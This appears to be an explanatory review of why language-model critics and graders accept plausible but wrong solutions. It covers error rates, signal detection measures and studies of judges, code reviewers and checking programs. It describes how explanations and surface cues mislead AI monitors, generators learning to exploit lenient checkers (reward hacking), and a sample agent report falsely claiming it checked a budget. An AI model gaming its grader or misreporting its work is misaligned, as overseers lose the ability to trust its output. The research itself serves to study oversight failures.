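# Why language-model critics accept plausible but wrong solutions

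## What does a critic do, and how are its two kinds of error measured?

A *critic* is a language model that reads another model's solution and judges whether it is correct, often before any person sees it. The solution is the *candidate*, and the model that wrote it is the *generator*. Candidates include proofs, software patches, answers to medical questions and reports on tasks the generator has carried out. Papers may also call the critic a verifier, a judge, a grader or an overseer.

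A critic can make two kinds of error, rejecting a correct solution or accepting a wrong one. Many critics accept wrong solutions far more often than they reject correct ones. This imbalance is called *acceptance bias*, and it distinguishes them from critics that are merely noisy, which make both errors about equally often. There are several competing explanations for the bias, and comparing them requires first measuring the two errors separately.

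### What goes in and what comes out

A critic receives at least a problem and a candidate solution. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the critic as a function that takes these inputs and returns 0 or 1. In the paper's experiments, the critic writes out its reasoning and then ends with "correct" or "incorrect".

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave critics more material: an image, a question, a candidate answer and, in some conditions, an explanation supporting that answer. Each critic chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". It had no *reference answer*, meaning a known correct answer. It therefore had to work out for itself whether the candidate was right, whereas a critic with a reference can do much of the job by matching one answer against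 the other.

Some critics return a grade. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a model two attempts at a task, asks it to grade both on a 20-step scale, and averages the possible grades for each attempt, weighted by the probability the model assigns to them. Only the difference between the two results matters, so a bias that raises both equally cancels out. Acceptance bias is a problem for critics that must answer yes or no.

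A wrong candidate can read very well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built one around a request for the best French restaurant in Nashville, with budget, food and service all required. The candidate recommends Chateau West, which sits in the third of four price tiers and fails on budget. It comes with an orderly eight-step account of how the generator reached its choice, including the line "I specifically re-examined the budget evidence and confirmed" that the restaurant qualifies. That line is false, and one of the customer reviews on display complains about an 80-dollar meal for two. (With the contrary review always in view, the critics in this experiment caught nearly every such error.)

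However, critics can accept wrong solutions that are not fluent. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a model judge accepted a malformed solution that starts by miscopying the signs in the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ⋯ + 99 − 100.

### Where critics work

The simplest use of a critic is filtering. A generator makes many attempts at a problem, and the critic discards those it judges wrong. In *rejection sampling*, the generator keeps trying until the critic accepts an attempt. Filtering is attractive because models often succeed at least once in many tries. Kwok and colleagues calculate that a perfect critic choosing among attempts pooled from the whole leaderboard would solve 98.9 percent of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks for agents (models that act through tools over many steps).

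Critics also provide rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a checker scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can check a numerical answer, but a written proof has to be read and judged. In *QED-Nano* (2026), a small model learned to write proofs with another model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the grader. A critic's mistakes matter more here than in filtering because the generator learns from them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that a widely used training method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong responses.

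Critics also review agents' work, especially their code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes an early experiment with a critic that can be adjusted to search harder for bugs, at the risk of imagining more that do not exist. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an automatic reviewer now reads every pull request (a proposed code change) inside OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar system that reviews nearly every pull request at Anthropic.

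The two errors do not cost the same in each of these jobs. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate over-sensitive checks during training, but they want few false alarms from a reviewer that engineers can simply switch off. Their rule weighs the saving from a real bug, $S$, against the cost of checking the comment, $V$, and the damage from a false alarm, $A$. Rearranged, it tells the reviewer to speak up only when the probability that its finding is right exceeds

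$$\frac{V + A}{S + A}.$$

When false alarms cause a lot of trouble, the threshold for flagging code is high and the reviewer lets doubtful code through. A deployed critic may therefore lean toward acceptance by design.

### Two rates, and why accuracy hides them

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong candidates that the critic accepts. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. Papers do not always use these denominators. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports 33.6 percent "false positives" for its model judge, but this is 168 out of all 500 items, so the share among wrong candidates alone must be higher. Gupta and Joshi define the rate over wrong responses only but quote the 33.6 percent without adjusting it.

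Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, merges the two errors. The counts below belong to invented critics.

| Critic and test set | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, 100 correct and 100 wrong | 96 | 4 | 75 | 25 | 60.5% |
| Strict, 100 correct and 100 wrong | 25 | 75 | 4 | 96 | 60.5% |
| Lenient, 900 correct and 100 wrong | 864 | 36 | 75 | 25 | 88.9% |
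| Strict, 900 correct and 100 wrong | 225 | 675 | 4 | 96 | 32.1% |
| Accepts everything, 900 correct and 100 wrong | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

The lenient and strict critics have the same accuracy on the balanced set, but the lenient one mostly errs by accepting wrong solutions and the strict one by rejecting correct ones. When most candidates are correct, the lenient critic has high accuracy even though it still accepts three quarters of the wrong ones, and a critic that accepts everything has higher accuracy still. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with critics that judged model-written feedback on students' programs. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so the critics had high accuracy even though they caught little of the invalid feedback. The paper calls this pattern "agreeableness bias", a term that describes the asymmetry in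 the critics' errors without establishing that a habit of agreeing causes it.

Other single numbers can also hide errors. Cai and colleagues point out that a critic that rejects only two candidates, both wrong, has perfect precision over its rejections even though it has missed almost all the wrong candidates. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines "leniency" for checklist grading as the judge's total minus the true total, averaged over responses. False acceptances and false rejections offset each other, so a judge that makes many of both can score zero.

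The distinction matters in use. Under rejection sampling with unlimited tries, as Lu and colleagues show, the accuracy of what comes out approaches the critic's *precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If a share $g$ of the generator's attempts is correct, and the critic accepts a share $H$ of the correct candidates and $F$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{gH}{gH + (1-g)F}.$$

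If a generator is right half the time, about 56 percent of the solutions the lenient critic accepts are correct. With the strict critic, about 86 percent are correct, but it accepts only about one attempt in seven.

In theory, the two critics look alike again in training. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors scale the learning signal by the factor $1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$, which is 0.21 for both. But in code-generation experiments that they survey, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same value of that factor. The formula also does not cover errors that the generator can learn to trigger, because those are not random.

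### Discriminability and the bar for acceptance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, splits a critic's performance into two quantities. Suppose that each candidate gives the critic some amount of evidence that it is correct. Correct candidates tend to give more of it than wrong ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and the critic accepts whatever lands above a bar. *Discriminability*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. With $H$ and $F$ as above,

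$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of zero means the critic cannot tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A $c$ of zero means it rejects correct solutions at the same rate as it accepts wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means it accepts solutions more readily.

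For the lenient critic, $H = 0.96$ and $F = 0.75$, so $z(H) \approx 1.75$ and $z(F) \approx 0.67$, which gives $d' \approx 1.08$ and $c \approx -1.21$. The wrong candidates are centred at about −0.54 on this scale, so the bar is well below a typical wrong candidate. The strict critic has the same $d'$ and a $c$ of +1.21. If either critic moved its bar to zero, it would accept about 70 percent of correct candidates and 30 percent of wrong ones, and its accuracy on the balanced set would rise from 60.5 to about 70 percent. The position of the bar therefore accounts for most of the lenient critic's false acceptances. Reducing the false acceptance rate below 30 percent would require better discrimination, or a higher bar that also rejects more correct candidates.

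Real models can have similar accuracy but lean towards opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a related task, deciding when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on cases that need the tool and cases that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. Instructions also seem able to shift a model's threshold. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), one prompt for judging proofs gave high recall and low precision, and another gave the reverse.

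Papers differ in which response they count as positive, so readers have to check. Cai and colleagues count acceptance, as the formulas above do. Chen and colleagues count rejection, so a "hit" is a caught error and a more negative $c$ means the critic rejects more readily. Under their convention the lenient critic keeps its $d'$ of 1.08, but its $c$ becomes +1.21. The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" vary in the same way. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic research done with the help of language models, a "false negative" is a flaw that the verifier missed. Gupta and Joshi would call that a false positive.

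The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal widths in every condition it tested. It studied the probabilities that three small models gave their own answers, which differs from judging another model's work. But if critics' curves also have unequal widths, changing only the threshold for accepting a solution can make $d'$ appear to change. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 make $z$ infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly.

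A more serious limit affects comparisons between test sets. Dong and colleagues warn that $c$ depends on the mix of examples. Suppose a critic accepts 96 percent of correct candidates on two test sets, but the second contains subtler errors that raise $F$ from 0.25 to 0.75. Its $c$ then falls from −0.54 to −1.21. A very negative $c$ can therefore result from hard test cases as well as from a lenient critic.

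### The rival explanations

Six accounts of acceptance bias recur in the literature:

- Surface cues: critics respond to fluency, a confident tone or a coherent-sounding argument, all of which can change while correctness stays fixed.
- Length and formatting: critics take bulk and tidy layout as signs of sound work.
- Inability to check: critics cannot tell right from wrong on the problems in question, so their verdicts carry little information.
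- Acceptance by default: critics look for a flaw and accept when they find none, however shallow the search.
- Learned agreement: preference training has taught models to endorse what someone puts in front of them.
- Shared mistakes: critic and generator hold the same misconception, so the error looks right to both.

Most chat models go through *preference training* late in their development. Human or model raters compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model toward the kind of response that raters prefer. If raters reward agreement, the model can learn to agree.

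More than one of these accounts can be true at once. *Theorist Toolbox* notes both that a verifier that fails to break a claim has not certified it, and that if the proposer and verifier share a flawed lemma, neither would notice the flaw. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), critics reviewing agents' runs took longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of a finished task. On one benchmark they also barely separated false successes from real ones, never scoring above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A critic that cannot follow the work may well judge it by its length instead. But being unable to check the work cannot by itself bias a critic toward acceptance, because a critic that is merely guessing could as easily reject everything.

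## How strong is the tilt toward acceptance, and when does it reverse?

Acceptance bias can be very large. When Jain and colleagues had language models judge feedback on students' programs, most of the models accepted more than three quarters of the invalid feedback. But in other experiments, critics rejected a large share of correct work and accepted few errors. GPT-4o has shown both patterns.

### Fourteen critics and 366 student programs

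Fourteen models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same models then judged all of the feedback, including their own. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Feedback counted as valid if it identified a problem, suggested a fix, proposed a stylistic improvement or merely explained the code. It counted as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that the student had not written. The experts labelled 453 of the 5,973 items invalid.

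Most critics accepted more than 96 percent of the valid items but typically caught fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones. The lenient critic in the previous section has rates of exactly 96 and 25 percent, which give a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about −1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, catching 53.5 percent of the invalid items, the most of any model, and accepting 83.8 percent of the valid ones, the fewest. Those rates give a $d'$ of 1.07 and a $c$ of −0.45. If the two bell curves are equally wide, Gemini 2.5 Pro separated good feedback from bad about as well as the lenient critic but applied a stricter standard for acceptance.

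Voting helped only a little. A majority vote of all fourteen critics caught 19.2 percent of the invalid items, because most of the critics accept most items. So Jain and colleagues tried a "minority veto", which rejects an item as soon as a few critics object. The best version, which required four objections, caught 30.9 percent of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid ones, but choosing that threshold needed human labels.

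About 26 percent of the invalid items passed all fourteen critics (a figure caption in the paper gives 29 percent), and no voting rule can reject an item that every critic accepts. If each critic had independently missed 80 percent of the invalid items, only about 4 percent would have passed all fourteen. The critics therefore tended to fail on the same items. This may be because some errors are hard for any model to detect, the models share misconceptions, or some of the human labels are wrong.

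The paper's other correction estimates how good a generator is, allowing for the critics' leniency. Suppose that a share $g_i$ of generator $i$'s feedback is valid, and that critic $j$ accepts a share $v_j^+$ of valid items and rejects a share $v_j^-$ of invalid ones. The critic should then accept this share of the generator's output:

$$P_{ij} = g_i\,v_j^+ + (1-g_i)(1-v_j^-).$$

Fourteen generators and fourteen critics give 196 observed acceptance rates, from which the method estimates 42 unknowns. Without human labels, its maximum error is 15.8 percentage points, because a high acceptance rate can come from a good generator or a lenient critic. Penalizing estimates that differ from the human labels resolves much of this ambiguity. With five labelled generators, the error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 points, compared with a maximum of 2.8 for the best veto and 17.6 for the worst single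 critic. The method corrects the average but doesn't change individual verdicts, so it doesn't help a student identify which piece of feedback is wrong.

The method also assumes that a critic's two rates stay the same whichever model it judges, which is doubtful. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., 2026), the share of wrong solutions a critic caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the generator got stronger.

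It is also unclear whether the bias would be as large on other tasks. The critics' prompt said that the feedback came from a teaching assistant and included the assistant's corrected program. It also said that the feedback might be invalid, but the verdict in its worked example was "valid". Jain and colleagues did not vary these parts of the prompt, so some of the leniency could come from them.

### Milder cases of the same bias

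*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of solutions to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the reference answer. When judges gave one-word verdicts, the best three (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) were right about 89 percent of the time, and roughly 60 to 65 percent of their errors were false acceptances.

This figure is a share of errors, so the false acceptance rate also depends on how many solutions were wrong. It works out to about 6.5 false acceptances and 4 false rejections per 100 verdicts. If a quarter of the solutions were wrong, the judges accepted about 26 percent of the wrong ones and rejected about 5 percent of the correct ones. If half were wrong, those rates would be about 13 and 8 percent.

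Some of these false acceptances may not be mistakes by the judge. A program labeled each solution by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the reference, and it marked the solution wrong if it found no answer. A judge that accepted a correct but oddly formatted solution would then appear to have accepted a wrong one. The scores on some multiple-choice sets are also suspicious. Each judge had the correct answer to compare against, yet the three judges' accuracies were only 79.4 to 79.5 percent on HellaSwag and 87.8 to 88.0 percent on ARC-Easy. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the need for common sense, but errors in the scoring program could also explain why the scores are low and nearly identical.

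Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that language-model critics generally lean toward accepting. For example, the model judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* made 168 false acceptances on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. It also had 16.2 percent false negatives. If that percentage is also a share of all 500 problems, the judge made 81 false rejections, and about two thirds of its errors were false acceptances, close to the split among the small judges.

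On the same problem set, a checker that compares final answers by fixed rules had no false positives and 10.4 percent false negatives. So the problems alone don't produce the bias toward acceptance.

The survey also takes figures from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), where a weak judge graded answers against lists of criteria. The judge had 10.3 percent false positives and 6.8 percent false negatives on medical questions, and 19.8 and 4.4 percent on science questions. Its grades were compared with those of a panel of stronger models, so these figures would not reflect any leniency the judge and panel share.

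### Correct code that critics reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks. They asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement. When asked only for a yes or a no, GPT-4o accepted 2.4 percent of the buggy programs in the HumanEval collection and rejected 26.2 percent of the correct ones. In another collection, MBPP, it accepted 3.7 percent of the buggy programs and rejected 35.9 percent of the correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 74.7 percent of the correct MBPP programs.

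GPT-4o became even stricter when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. It rejected 58.5 percent of the correct HumanEval programs when it also had to explain its verdict, and 73.2 percent when it had to explain any objection and then repair the code. False acceptances fell from four programs to none.

Jin and Chen suggest that detailed prompts make models audit the code more deeply. But their prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation and the repair, so neither can inform it. A simpler reading is that a prompt that anticipates faults makes the model less willing to accept code. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval fit this. Between the shortest and the longest prompt, its criterion $c$ rises from 0.67 to 1.07, while its sensitivity $d'$ rises only from 2.6 to 2.9.

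The effect is not universal. When Mistral Small had to explain its judgments, it accepted 14.6 percent of the buggy HumanEval programs, up from 6.7 percent, and rejected slightly fewer correct ones. With the plain prompt, it accepted 40 percent of the buggy programs in QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known defects, and rejected 40 percent of the correct ones.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the reasons the critics gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half (48.2 percent), the critic alleged an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. In another 14.1 percent, the critic cited a requirement that the task did not contain. Critics rarely complained about style or speed.

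GPT-4o was also one of the critics of student feedback. The strictest critic there, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 46.5 percent of the invalid feedback and rejected 16.2 percent of the valid feedback, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least 46.5 percent and rejected at most 16.2 percent. With Jin and Chen's plain prompt, GPT-4o accepted at most 10.9 percent of the buggy programs in any collection and rejected at least 26.2 percent of the correct ones. The two experiments may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with leniency being a fixed trait of the model.

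### Critics that write a checking program

A model can also check work by writing a program to do it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks. For each task, the model had to write a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any proposed solution. It then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary errors and attempts to cheat the check.

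Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 percent of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 percent of the invalid ones. Two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, had the best overall scores. GPT-6 Astra came first, accepting 67.4 percent of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6 percent of invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 67.7 percent and rejected 86.3 percent. Acceptance of valid solutions varied widely by type of task. Averaged over the models, it was 79.2 percent when the programs only had to check calls to software tools, 40.2 percent when they checked code changes, and 27.7 percent when they checked what an agent had done to its environment.

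In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, 88 to 96 percent of these false rejections came from programs that returned "fail" for every test case of their task. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs did this. Such programs also reject every invalid solution, so they make a model look better at catching invalid solutions than it is.

If 70 of Astra's programs reject everything and account for 94 percent of its false rejections, its programs for the remaining tasks would, as roughly estimated, wrongly reject only about 3 percent of valid solutions and fail to reject about 8 percent of invalid ones. This estimate combines figures from different runs, and leaving out the programs that reject everything is bound to make the rest look more lenient. Still, the reversal comes more from broken programs than from a strict standard applied across all tasks.

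The faults can be small. One program for a banking task listed the tools that a solution could use, left out a permitted query about the customer's past disputes, and so rejected all nine valid solutions. Another identified office items by keyword, and its list lacked "headphones". Yin and colleagues traced 16 programs with faults of this kind. Eight had passed the model's own tests, but those tests used only solutions that the faulty condition allowed. The model submitted each of the other eight without ever seeing it accept a correct solution. The researchers picked these programs to explain failures, so the even split can't be used to estimate how common each problem is.

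A model that reads a solution and overlooks a flaw will accept the solution, whereas a model that writes a list of conditions and overlooks a legitimate way of doing the task will produce a program that rejects solutions that use it. Other evidence in Gupta and Joshi suggests that running code is not strict in itself and that the effect depends on how the tests are produced. In one audit, 61.9 percent of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the known correct patch. By contrast, the original MBPP tests pass 15.3 percent of the model-written programs that an extended set of tests rejects, although inspection found only about half of those programs to be wrong.

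### What changes along with the direction

Reward models, which score solutions, can also be strict. Gupta and Joshi cite *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), on AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. Turning a score into a verdict requires a cut-off, and these rates correspond to a high one, with a $c$ of about +0.9. The model's $d'$ was about 2.3, so with a lower cut-off it could have made both errors at a rate of about 12 percent.

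| Critics | What they judged | Source of the wrong candidates | Wrong, not rejected | Correct, not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most critics in Jain and colleagues | Feedback on student programs | Models' own mistakes | Typically over 75% | Under 4% |
| GPT-4o in Jin and Chen, plain prompt | Short programs | Planted or known bugs | 2.4–10.9% | 26.2–35.9% |
| 19 models in Yin and colleagues | Agents' solutions, through a checking program | Constructed test cases | 3.7–20.8% | 29.8–78.9% |
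| AceMath-7B-RM, as reported by Gupta and Joshi | Mathematical answers | Artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The wrong candidates in the lenient case were mistakes that models made while trying to be right, whereas those in the strict cases were mostly planted or constructed errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot, which would lower the false acceptance rate, but that cannot explain why critics reject so much correct work. The correct candidates differed too. The valid feedback came from language models, while Jin and Chen used the benchmarks' own reference programs. Critics might be readier to accept model-written text whether or not it is right, but none of these comparisons changes only the author.

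Instructions can make a critic, at least a weak one, too lenient or too strict. Laddha and colleagues told critics to be one or the other. The lenient instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8 to 76.6 percent because the model accepted more wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The strict instruction cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6 to 75.7 percent when it reasoned at length, because it rejected more correct answers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely changed when it gave one-word verdicts, which Laddha and colleagues interpret as a sign of a stable standard. But its accuracy could also stay level if wrongly accepted solutions replaced wrongly rejected ones, or the reverse.

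The software around a model also affects how readily it accepts solutions. When Yin and colleagues ran Qwen3.7 Plus inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, instead of their common framework, its programs accepted 34.0 percent of valid solutions, down from 57.6, and rejected 92.1 percent of invalid ones, up from 82.6. By contrast, with more reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's checks of tool calls in the common framework accepted 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones.

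Whether a critic leans toward accepting or rejecting solutions can change with the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the share of correct responses wrongly rejected was 49.0 percent on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent on the easiest.

An adequate explanation of acceptance bias must therefore also explain the reversals. GPT-4o rejects many correct programs even when asked only for a yes or no, so if preference training has taught models to agree, something about reviewing code must override that habit. The idea that critics accept by default fits the contrast between critics that read solutions and critics that write programs, but it does not explain why critics report nonexistent bugs.

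## Do wrong solutions pass because they are plausible and confidently argued?

A critic that cannot easily tell whether a solution is correct may judge it by how it reads. Correct solutions tend to be coherent, fluent and confident, so a critic could treat these qualities as signs of correctness and accept a wrong solution that has them. Coherence is the least superficial of the three, because an incoherent argument often contains a mistake. It still counts as a surface cue here because a capable writer can argue coherently for a false answer.

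If this account is right, changing the argument for an answer but not the answer itself should change a critic's verdict. Researchers have tested this by varying explanations, chains of reasoning, tone and records of the generator's steps, with mixed results.

### When a good argument is evidence

Relying on surface cues can be reasonable. Suppose a critic has no means of checking a solution, but knows that a share $a$ of correct solutions and a share $b$ of wrong ones are coherent. By Bayes's rule, finding that a solution is coherent should change the odds that it is correct as follows:

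$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and 90 percent of the correct ones but only 60 percent of the wrong ones are coherent. A coherent solution then has a 60 percent chance of being correct, so a critic that ignored coherence would lose useful information. But if the generator argues just as coherently for its wrong answers, coherence is no evidence of correctness. It could even become evidence against correctness if training rewards the generator for whatever the critic accepts, because the generator might learn to make its weakest solutions the most coherent.

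Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, argue that correct reasoning often implies a correct answer, but that flawed reasoning does not imply a wrong one, because developers typically train reasoning models on the final answer alone. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the phrases models use to express confidence are an unreliable sign of whether their answers are right, at least for brief answers in English.

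Signal detection theory can show whether a cue helped a critic. Using a cue that tracks correctness raises $d'$, the critic's ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. If the cue is equally common in both, using it leaves $d'$ roughly unchanged but lowers $c$, the critic's threshold for accepting a solution, whenever the cue is present. In an experiment, researchers decide which solutions get the cue, so a critic can go wrong by following a rule that works well elsewhere. Such a result shows that the critic is easy to mislead, but it doesn't show that the critic is irrational.

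### The same answer with and without an explanation

The cleanest test is JUPE, a benchmark by Cai and colleagues that keeps the image, question and candidate answer fixed and varies only the explanation. Its 180 main questions concern medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini answered all of them, getting 84 right and 96 wrong, and wrote the explanations. A "plain" explanation is a justification of 80 to 100 words, written after the model had answered. One example gives Ethiopia as the country with the second-lowest value because its line is just above Pakistan's, the lowest, at the right-hand end of the chart. A "step-by-step" explanation is the reasoning that the model produced along with its answer. The benchmark also includes deliberately persuasive rewrites and two controls, a vacuous explanation and a mismatched one.

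Fourteen critics from five model families judged every answer. The table gives their average error rates and the average change in $c$ from the condition with no explanation.

| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Change in $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain | 70.3% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step | 71.4% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive | 70.1% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
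| Vacuous | 54.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Mismatched | 25.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

Plain explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and step-by-step explanations cut it by 13.8. Critics also accepted correct answers more often, by almost as much. So the explanations made critics more willing to accept answers in general, but on average did not clearly help or harm their ability to tell right from wrong. The average change in $d'$, which measures that ability, was between +0.04 and +0.09, with confidence intervals that included zero. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3 percent to between 56.4 and 56.7 percent.

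A critic accepted 36 to 39 percent of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" on their own once they came with a plausible explanation, and it called 23 percent "definitely correct". Some of these reversals would happen anyway, because critics are inconsistent. With vacuous text instead of a plausible explanation, the figures were 10 and 7 percent.

However, critics also accepted 57.6 percent of the wrong answers that came without an explanation. The average rates imply a $c$ of about −0.46 for bare answers and −0.84 for answers with a plain explanation. Explanations therefore nearly doubled the bias toward accepting answers, but something else must account for the bias on bare answers.

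The effect also appears with other material. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain explanations instead, rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points. In a separate set of questions about locating objects, with explanations by Grok 4.6, rejection fell from 73.0 to 57.5 percent. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it further, to 50.3 percent, although the box only showed where the wrong object was. When the researchers merged answer and explanation into a single response, which is how solutions usually reach a critic, explanations raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from about 0.14.

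### Support for the answer matters more than style

The vacuous control text refers to "carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" without mentioning anything in the image or the answer. It moved critics slightly toward rejection, so the mere presence of an explanation, or of more text, does not by itself make critics more likely to accept an answer.

The mismatched text was a step-by-step explanation taken from a different question in the same field. It moved all fourteen critics toward rejection, most of them by a lot, even though it was about as fluent as the plausible explanations. Its perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, was 53, while theirs was between 45 and 60. Fluency alone therefore does not get a wrong answer accepted, because the explanation has to support that particular answer.

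Both controls can themselves make a critic less likely to accept an answer. Four human raters found the vacuous text harder to read than the plausible explanations (3.2 against about 4.8 on a five-point scale), so it may lose some acceptance for being badly written. In the mismatched condition, an explanation of Tajikistan's disease statistics attached to an unrelated answer is good evidence that the generator malfunctioned, so it is reasonable for a critic to become stricter. The gap between mismatched and plausible explanations therefore overstates how much supporting the answer raises acceptance. Comparing plausible explanations with no explanation gives a fairer estimate.

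Added rhetoric made no difference on average. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, storytelling and appeals to experts. Three models then rated how much each version tried to sway the reader by means other than describing the evidence. Across the techniques, these ratings had zero correlation with the fall in rejections. Threats, which rated highest, cut the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and an information-dense style, which rated lowest, cut it by 14.4.

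Rhetoric most likely had little effect because the rewriter had to keep the original evidence and reasoning, so every version already contained an argument for the answer. Pushy language may also persuade some critics and put others off, since there was little agreement among critics on which techniques worked. The average rating for rhetoric never reached 3 on a five-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show how very heavy-handed arguments would affect critics.

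### Critics that resisted, and prompts meant to help the rest

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw a plausible explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5 percent to between 63.5 and 67.7 percent. Its $c$ rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the explanation was plain, step-by-step, persuasive or vacuous, so the content seems to have had little effect. Skill at answering the questions does not explain why it became stricter, because Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient despite answering 73.9 percent of them correctly, compared with 65.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

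One difference is that Gemini 3.1 Pro may have thought a little before answering. The researchers set every model to the least reasoning its interface allowed, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. But when six open models reasoned before giving their verdicts, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.10 to 0.12 on the usual four-label scale. Reasoning did not make these critics stricter either, since their ratings of wrong answers were higher even without explanations.

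GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1 percent to between 34.4 and 39.3 percent. Its $d'$, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.22 to 0.50 with plausible explanations. But it also rose by 0.29 with vacuous text, so the gain is hard to attribute to the content of the explanations. On the questions about locating objects, Luna behaved more like the others, and its rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 75.0 to about 70 percent.

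Cai and colleagues also tried to protect ten of the critics by adding one sentence to the prompt. Without the added sentence, these critics rejected 40.2 percent of wrong answers that came with no explanation and 24.4 percent of those that came with a persuasive one. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the second figure to 30.4 percent, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5 percent. Warning them that the explanation might bias or persuade them brought it to about 25 percent. Asking them to summarize the explanation first left it almost unchanged, at 24.2 percent.

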